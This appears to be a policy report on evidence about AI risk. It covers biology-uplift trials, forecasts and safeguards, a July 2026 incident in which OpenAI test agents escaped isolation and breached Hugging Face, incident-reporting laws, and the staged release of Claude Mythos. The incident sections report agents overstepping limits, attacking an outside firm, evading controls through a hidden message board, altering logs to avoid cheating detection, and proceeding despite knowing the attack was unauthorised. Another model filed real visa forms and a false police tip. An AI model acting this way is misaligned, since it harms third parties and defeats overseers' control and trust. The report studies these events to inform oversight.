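The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, four new frontier models came out while it was running. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing several models together adds little to the total. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

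### Why exams and laboratory work give different results

Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. But people who used AI more heavily were no more successful, so the problem was not simply too little use. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task is a better way to learn it.

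Sceptics can take the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people acquire through practice. Concerned researchers can reply that the models were not good enough yet. Because the main result fits both explanations and the models are now out of date, neither side has to change its mind about current models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, helps to separate the two explanations. It looked at a planning step that people could complete entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having completed this step correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, instead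 of the 21% that the original count implied.

The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who plan well may also be better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from AI seems to explain part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

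Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue more broadly against relying on inexperience as a barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they say the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the people without AI kept the cells alive, which the organisers had expected beginners to find difficult. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, and the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials.

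### How the results changed forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters before most of this evidence existed. It asked for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how the answer would change under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives these medians for the experts:

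| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030, on a test that was well within the participants' own field. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

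If the experts had predicted their own reactions correctly, their estimates of the risk should then have risen towards 1.5%, but that does not seem to have happened. After o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, and their median estimate was still 0.3%. They were not necessarily the same people as before, and some may not have heard about o3's result. But others may have decided, once a model had achieved the score, that an exam score was weaker evidence of danger than they had assumed. This is a reason to be careful with any study that asks people how future evidence would change their minds, including the 2023 one.

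The later survey also asked people to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report these medians for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
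| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for beginners. The groups were small, though, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, about as much as such an uncertain result justifies. The forecasts also moved noticeably closer together, but this can't all be attributed to the trial, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions.

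### Why the groups were closer than on extinction

In the 2025 study, the superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. But in the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's.

Part of the reason is probably that the question was about a single year in the near future and a familiar kind of event, since epidemics and laboratory accidents happen. Participants did not have to judge whether AI would escape human control, or how societies would adapt over the rest of the century. The choice of participants also matters, because the institute selected these experts mainly for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, whereas it had built the 2023 study around people who disagreed strongly about AI.

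Close medians can also hide a lot of disagreement. Before the 77 forecasters learned the trial result, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. That is a 200-fold difference, larger than the roughly 170-fold difference between the two camps' median forecasts of existential catastrophe at the end of the 2023 study. Experts can therefore disagree widely even on a specific question about biology, but their disagreements need not follow the division between worried specialists and sceptical generalists.

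### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

Developers once used benchmarks to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that knew less than an expert probably couldn't replace one. METR points out that this argument stopped working when models overtook the experts. A high score was only weak evidence of danger, so developers had to decide what to do without a clear answer.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies chose to add safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic had found in small trials that its models helped novices plan how to acquire such weapons. Zhang and colleagues write that this finding was one reason Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4.

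This can be a reasonable decision even for someone who thinks the danger is small. In the institute's influenza scenario, the safeguards lowered the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. A sceptic who thought the reduction was ten times smaller would still expect to save at least 85 lives a year. Developers would have to spend months on engineering, and their models would refuse some legitimate scientific questions. Developers could not achieve the full reduction alone, because the scenario also assumed a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

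No test can rule out a danger completely. Failing to rule one out may justify a filter that blocks a few questions, but more restrictive measures, such as a long ban on a useful model, would need stronger evidence.

Safeguards do not necessarily work either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Some of the questions may not have been hazardous enough to trigger a refusal, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence about the stricter protections introduced that year.

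### What tests can miss

A test can underestimate a model if nobody tries hard enough to draw out its abilities. Reilly and colleagues found that agents often chose the wrong next experiment but did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. A determined user might find such a hint by trial and error. People may also need months to learn to use a new model well or to build tools that make it more useful, so an eight-week trial would miss some of the resulting gains.

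Benchmarks also become too easy, and METR says models now beat most new ones within months. Once every new model beats the experts, a higher score no longer changes anyone's conclusion. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests apart from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

The laboratory trial avoided some of these problems, but it covered only novices following established methods. AI might be more dangerous when a team of experts uses it to attempt something new. METR expects this case to be much harder to study, because experts are hard to recruit and success at a new task is hard to define.

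Trials also take far longer than the days or weeks that companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running them about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. This would work for models that a company can later withdraw or restrict, but not for those whose weights are already public.

### Agreeing on what a result would mean

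Amazon's study shows how much a test's conclusion can depend on the rule for interpreting the results. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Experts judged the AI's instructions to be expert-quality for 19% of the biological plans, well above the 10% threshold for that measure. But Amazon's rule counted a model as giving uplift only if it exceeded every threshold.

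A rule this strict prevents false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger. A concerned researcher might have preferred to act on the quality of the instructions alone. Amazon chose the rule for its own model, so neither camp is committed to accepting the result. Laws that require developers to test their models solve this problem only if they also specify how to interpret the results.

The two camps would first have to agree on the smallest effect that matters, because that determines how many people a trial needs. A trial the size of Active Site's would probably detect a rise in success from 5% to 25%. But a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site's, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a trial is too small to detect the effect that worries one side, that side has no reason to accept a null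 result.

They would also have to say how each result would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues have begun to do this. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, the forecast would be 1.3%. A government that had decided to act at 1% would therefore act on the second result but not the first, and both sides would know this before the trial began.

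Finally, they would need to agree on when a result expires, or the losing side could always call it out of date. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that such forecasts may be too low. It also suggests a workable rule. Researchers could ask each new model the questions that earlier participants asked, and treat a null result as expired once the model gives correct advice on the steps that earlier models got wrong.

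## Incident reporting after the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of 2026

Unlike trials, whose conditions researchers choose, incident reports can show what AI systems do when nobody intended it. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Three American states and the European Union had already passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but most of what the public knows about the breach comes from companies that chose to disclose it.

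### The breach

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the agents' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another in a system meant for storing software, divided up the work and attacked outside companies. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

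| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage without knowing the significance of the messages. Their repairs erase the message board, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | The agents rebuild the message board and get back onto the internet |
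| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that it was responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

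Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the breach. It first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran a model with public weights on its own computers. The rules agreed at Asilomar had similarly hindered experiments to test whether recombinant DNA was dangerous.

The known damage was small. The agents obtained some private data and login details, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

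### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study why the agents had behaved as they did. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the message board, and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

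METR and Redwood also corrected the first account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) had said on 21 July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it checked whether they had cheated. They also altered records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so all this was unnecessary.

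The correction matters to both camps because falsifying records to avoid detection is closer to what concerned researchers fear than looking up answers, which is a familiar kind of cheating. A report filed within a few days of the discovery would probably have given the wrong motive.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that the investigators could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and responded. OpenAI concedes that the May signs should have led to an earlier response, but no outside investigator has established who knew about them or why the tests continued.

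Forlini noted that OpenAI's report also left out the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help show whether the agents were under unusual pressure to succeed. It is also unclear whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave this way. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during one run that contributed to the research model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full outside study could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves.

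### What the laws required

Only the EU and China had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Illinois was the last of the three American states to act. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers (Dunne, 2026).

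California did not require OpenAI to report the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be.

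The three state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the large-scale harm that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

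The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met every condition. The later finding about altered records strengthens the evidence of deception. An increased risk of catastrophe is harder to show because the breach caused no injuries and limited damage, although OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

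California's official gave the state's view 16 days before the detailed findings came out. A developer may similarly need to finish an investigation before it can tell whether the law requires a report. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, because the purpose of a report is to produce the information an investigation would uncover.

| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who else can see it |
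|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement or public safety agencies for imminent risks | Officials may share it within government, but the public cannot request it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Authorised staff |
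| EU AI Act | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Developers need not routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry |

The sources for the deadlines are KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (California), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (New York), and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (EU). Illinois's emergency management agency administers the state's law.

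Even the shortest of these deadlines would not have revealed the breach sooner, because OpenAI went public one day after linking its agents to the attack. Most of the delay came earlier. The agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about eight days before OpenAI's alert, and the first warning signs appeared eight weeks before the public disclosure. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to discover incidents faster.

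New York's deadline can also start when a developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If one team has the facts and the people responsible for reporting do not, lawyers could argue about whether the company knew.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use. That would alert an official to a problem, but it would not help a sceptic and a concerned researcher agree on what had gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the emergency. This would suit the Hugging Face case, in which the main facts took more than a month to emerge.

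Starting in January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature an annual report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the threshold excludes events like this breach, the report could be nearly empty in a year with several serious failures, and readers might find that reassuring.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed.

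### Other incidents and how long they took to surface

More cases emerged as companies searched their records. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the same episode, and a few more during other tests. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

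*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two less dramatic cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was told to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew.

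Several of the incidents disclosed between July and October dated from May or July and came to light because companies were looking harder. The surge in disclosures therefore partly reflects better searching, and does not show that agents suddenly began to misbehave more often.

The laws would also miss incidents that no frontier developer can observe. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses a demonstration from June as its main example. University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. The developer of such a model may never learn how people use it. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to the companies that adapt and deploy models.

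### The federal response

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella explain that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that state laws cover leaks of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

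In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force, told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. A demand from a task force is weaker than a law with penalties, and how soon an incident is disclosed still depends on when the developer notices it.

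The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer reports its main definitions:

- **Control incident.** An agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the rules, controls or security measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
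- **Control near miss.** An event falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An agent's misbehavior does not count as a control incident if it happened mainly because an outsider tricked the agent. Even people who doubt that AI will act against its operators accept that criminals will misuse it, so this exclusion separates a more disputed risk from a less disputed one.

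The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident. The messages and internet access in May would be at least a near miss, and arguably an incident. Under this guidance, staff would have had reason to raise the alarm about six weeks before the attack. They would also have had to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting the system.

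GovAI's brief, published in September, goes further in seven recommendations for compulsory reporting:

1. Include near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which give legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
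7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on tracing agents addresses a weakness exposed in July, when neither the victim nor the developer knew who was responsible. Without OpenAI's alert, outsiders might have continued to suspect a criminal gang, and the breach would have been recorded as evidence of misuse rather than loss of control.

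An independent investigation would probably do the most to narrow disagreements about a particular event, because it could cover the questions that OpenAI excluded, but it is also the most expensive recommendation. Requiring companies to keep their records costs much less and makes a later investigation possible, so it is a sensible first step.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

The best-known model for collecting reports of near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

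OpenAI had a similar problem internally. One team noticed the agents' messages, but the people who later handled the outage did not understand their significance.

The FAA began collecting reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over as a neutral recipient with no power to punish them. Its staff read each report, call the pilot if they need more detail, and remove names before adding the report to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards.

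If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still record the violation but will normally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it does not apply to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Even this many reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary, several people may describe the same event, and a pilot who expects a penalty has an extra reason to file. If reports of confusion at one airport double, confusion may have doubled, or pilots may have heard that others were complaining. The count gives only a minimum. NASA uses the reports to find out what can go wrong and why, and leaves measuring rates to other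 methods.

Several features of aviation incident reporting would be hard to copy for AI. A pilot usually knows when something nearly went wrong, while an AI developer may need good monitoring to notice. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but readers could often guess which of a few frontier developers had filed a report. Aviation reports also come from individuals, whereas the new AI laws mainly require companies to report. A confidential channel for engineers might have brought the May warning signs to someone who understood them, even if the company had not yet decided what they meant.

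### Candour, liability and publicity

Useful reports also carry legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. OpenAI faces this risk because California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach.

Companies that volunteer information can also end up worse off than those that keep quiet because, as Arnold and Llerena note, they attract more scrutiny. Compulsory reporting reduces this disadvantage by making everyone disclose the same things. The European Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help a little, but the facts in the report can still damage the company.

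Protection for AI incident reports could follow the aviation rules, which protect someone who reports a mistake before it causes an accident but leave the accident itself to investigators and the courts. Applied to OpenAI, such a rule might have protected an early report about the forbidden messages but not the break-in at Hugging Face. The rule would also need to require the company to fix the problem. Otherwise, a developer could file a report, continue the test and claim protection for whatever followed.

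Publicity can distort the record in the other direction, because an AI company may benefit from publicizing that its models are powerful enough to hack another firm. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The statement did invite defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models, but it also admitted to an attack on another company, which is damaging publicity. Public pressure also led OpenAI to promise a fuller account, which other AI executives had demanded, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported.

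The breach was somewhat harder to conceal or exaggerate because the victim, Hugging Face, was independent of OpenAI. Hugging Face published its own technical account, with code and evidence from its systems, four weeks before OpenAI published one.

### What the reports can settle

The Hugging Face breach began in a test, but OpenAI had not planned the attack, and the victim was a real company with no part in the experiment. It is therefore hard to maintain that agents evade controls only in artificial tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, an objection sceptics have often raised.

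The breach does not show how often agents attack computer infrastructure, because a list of incidents leaves out the occasions when nothing happened. Even the share of attackers on the message board, 700 of 1,200 agents, is a poor estimate of that rate, because those agents influenced one another and were not a sample of agents in ordinary use. Incident reports can still help researchers decide what to measure. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Outside researchers could repeat such measurements if they had access to the models.

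It is even less clear whether the behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. The best question in the 2023 forecasting study was whether, outside the laboratory, models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The agents acquired access and computing resources that nobody had given them. But OpenAI's account describes no agent copying its own model or resisting shutdown, so the breach answers only part of that question.

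Many people treat the breach as a warning sign. One of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. The agents' messages support this view. Some agents recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. One had doubts and paused until another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

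The breach can also be seen as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave hacking agents some tasks that may have been impossible, let them work for a very long time, and ran the test without the monitoring it used elsewhere. The company says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". On this reading, the remedy is better isolation, monitoring and management, as at any company that handles dangerous software.

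The claim about monitoring warrants some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. They should be good at detecting it, but future agents may misbehave in ways nobody has seen. The more worrying evidence is also limited because the outside investigators studied one episode at one company, with safeguards reduced.

How much the breach should change a sceptic's forecast depends on how surprising it was. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and would have said beforehand that a breach like this was 90% likely by 2026 even if no catastrophe ever follows. The breach can have been at most 100% likely if a catastrophe does follow, so it multiplies the sceptic's odds by at most 1.11, which raises the forecast to about 0.11%. For another sceptic who starts at 0.1% but would have called the breach only 5% likely without a catastrophe, it could multiply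 the odds by up to 20 and raise the forecast to about 2%. People can easily claim afterwards that they saw an incident coming, so incident reports would narrow the disagreement more if both sides recorded their expectations in advance.

If poor security was the main cause of the breach, incidents per task should fall as developers improve isolation and monitoring, even as models become more capable. If capable agents tend to find ways around whatever controls they face, new kinds of incident should keep appearing at companies that have fixed the weaknesses behind earlier ones. Reports that covered near misses and internal tests, and gave the number of tasks agents had run, could begin to show which is happening. None of the American state laws requires incident reports to include that number.

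## Staged release: Claude Mythos and the Utah prescribing pilot

A developer that first gives a new system to a small, known group can count both the tasks the system is used for and the incidents that occur. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes this as *staged release*, in which a developer widens access over a set period and uses the time between stages to study possible harms and watch for misuse. Companies usually set the stages themselves, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Utah's state government instead agreed on the stages with a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments.

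### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, explains that the company wanted time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models got larger. OpenAI published four versions over nine months, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights.

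The staged release of GPT-2 produced some useful data. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the second largest 6.72. A version less than half the size of the second largest scored 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

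However, OpenAI's final announcement did not specify a credibility score that would have stopped the release. The company also had less control over the timing than the plan suggests. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, and that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated it in August, three months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, partly to give the field a full test case.

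### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

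The company said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic published technical details of several flaws that developers had already fixed. For others, it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. But the dispute was about how much the search cost and how much people helped, which a hash can't show.

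On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. In April Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on better safeguards, but had not named a measurable standard for them. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, so access for the riskiest uses is still staged.

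### The dispute over hype

Some people accepted Anthropic's reasons at once. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction on the day it was announced. Others suspected that the restriction was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". The podcast host Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question, after critics had called an earlier video of his alarmist.

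The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute calls it a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly. As Quinn reported for the news site Digit, the institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-step attacks on vulnerable networks, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

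In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two abilities that much of the argument had treated as one. An attacker must be able to find a weakness in software and then *exploit* it, which means working out how to use the weakness to crash a program or take control of it.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The range for Mythos is wide, but even three months is a real jump.

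The review also explained why some sceptics had seen no difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos and a much stronger April version, which it gave to partners. Some of the published scores came from the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also so easy for both models that they could hardly show a difference. The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release, which sceptics had pointed out, is weak evidence about the stronger version of Mythos.

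The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. Mozilla, a partner that makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. Another partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

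But organisations were also spending far more on the search. If they had spent 3.6 times as much on an older model that found flaws at the same cost, the count could have risen just as far. The start-up AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

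Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thinks the practical gain may mostly be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. Five findings from curl are too few to test this.

### What would have settled it sooner

The review narrowed the dispute about exploitation within about two months, but the partners' work contributed little. Most of the evidence came from benchmarks, including two new ones that were hard enough to show differences between the models. The partners had mainly used Mythos to fix their software, which was the purpose of the programme, so their reports did not include a fair comparison with anything else.

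Such a comparison would have been fairly easy to arrange. Anthropic could have asked a few partners to run Mythos and its previous best model on the same code with the same budget. Security engineers could then have judged the reported flaws without knowing which model had found them. Equal budgets would have ruled out the main rival explanation, higher spending. Anthropic said it had found thousands of flaws in "a few weeks", so a useful answer might have taken no longer. Even a simple log of what each partner spent per confirmed flaw would have helped, and Anthropic could have required one in return for free use of Mythos.

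People could support the restriction without agreeing on the size of the jump in ability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was on trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. He still thought AI had become dangerous enough at hacking to make Project Glasswing necessary. He based this view on AI's absolute level of ability, so evidence about the trend could hardly change it.

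The restriction also made it harder to judge the model's danger from what happened after its release. If no wave of attacks follows a limited release, a concerned observer can credit the limits and a sceptic can say there was never much danger, because both would have predicted that result.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

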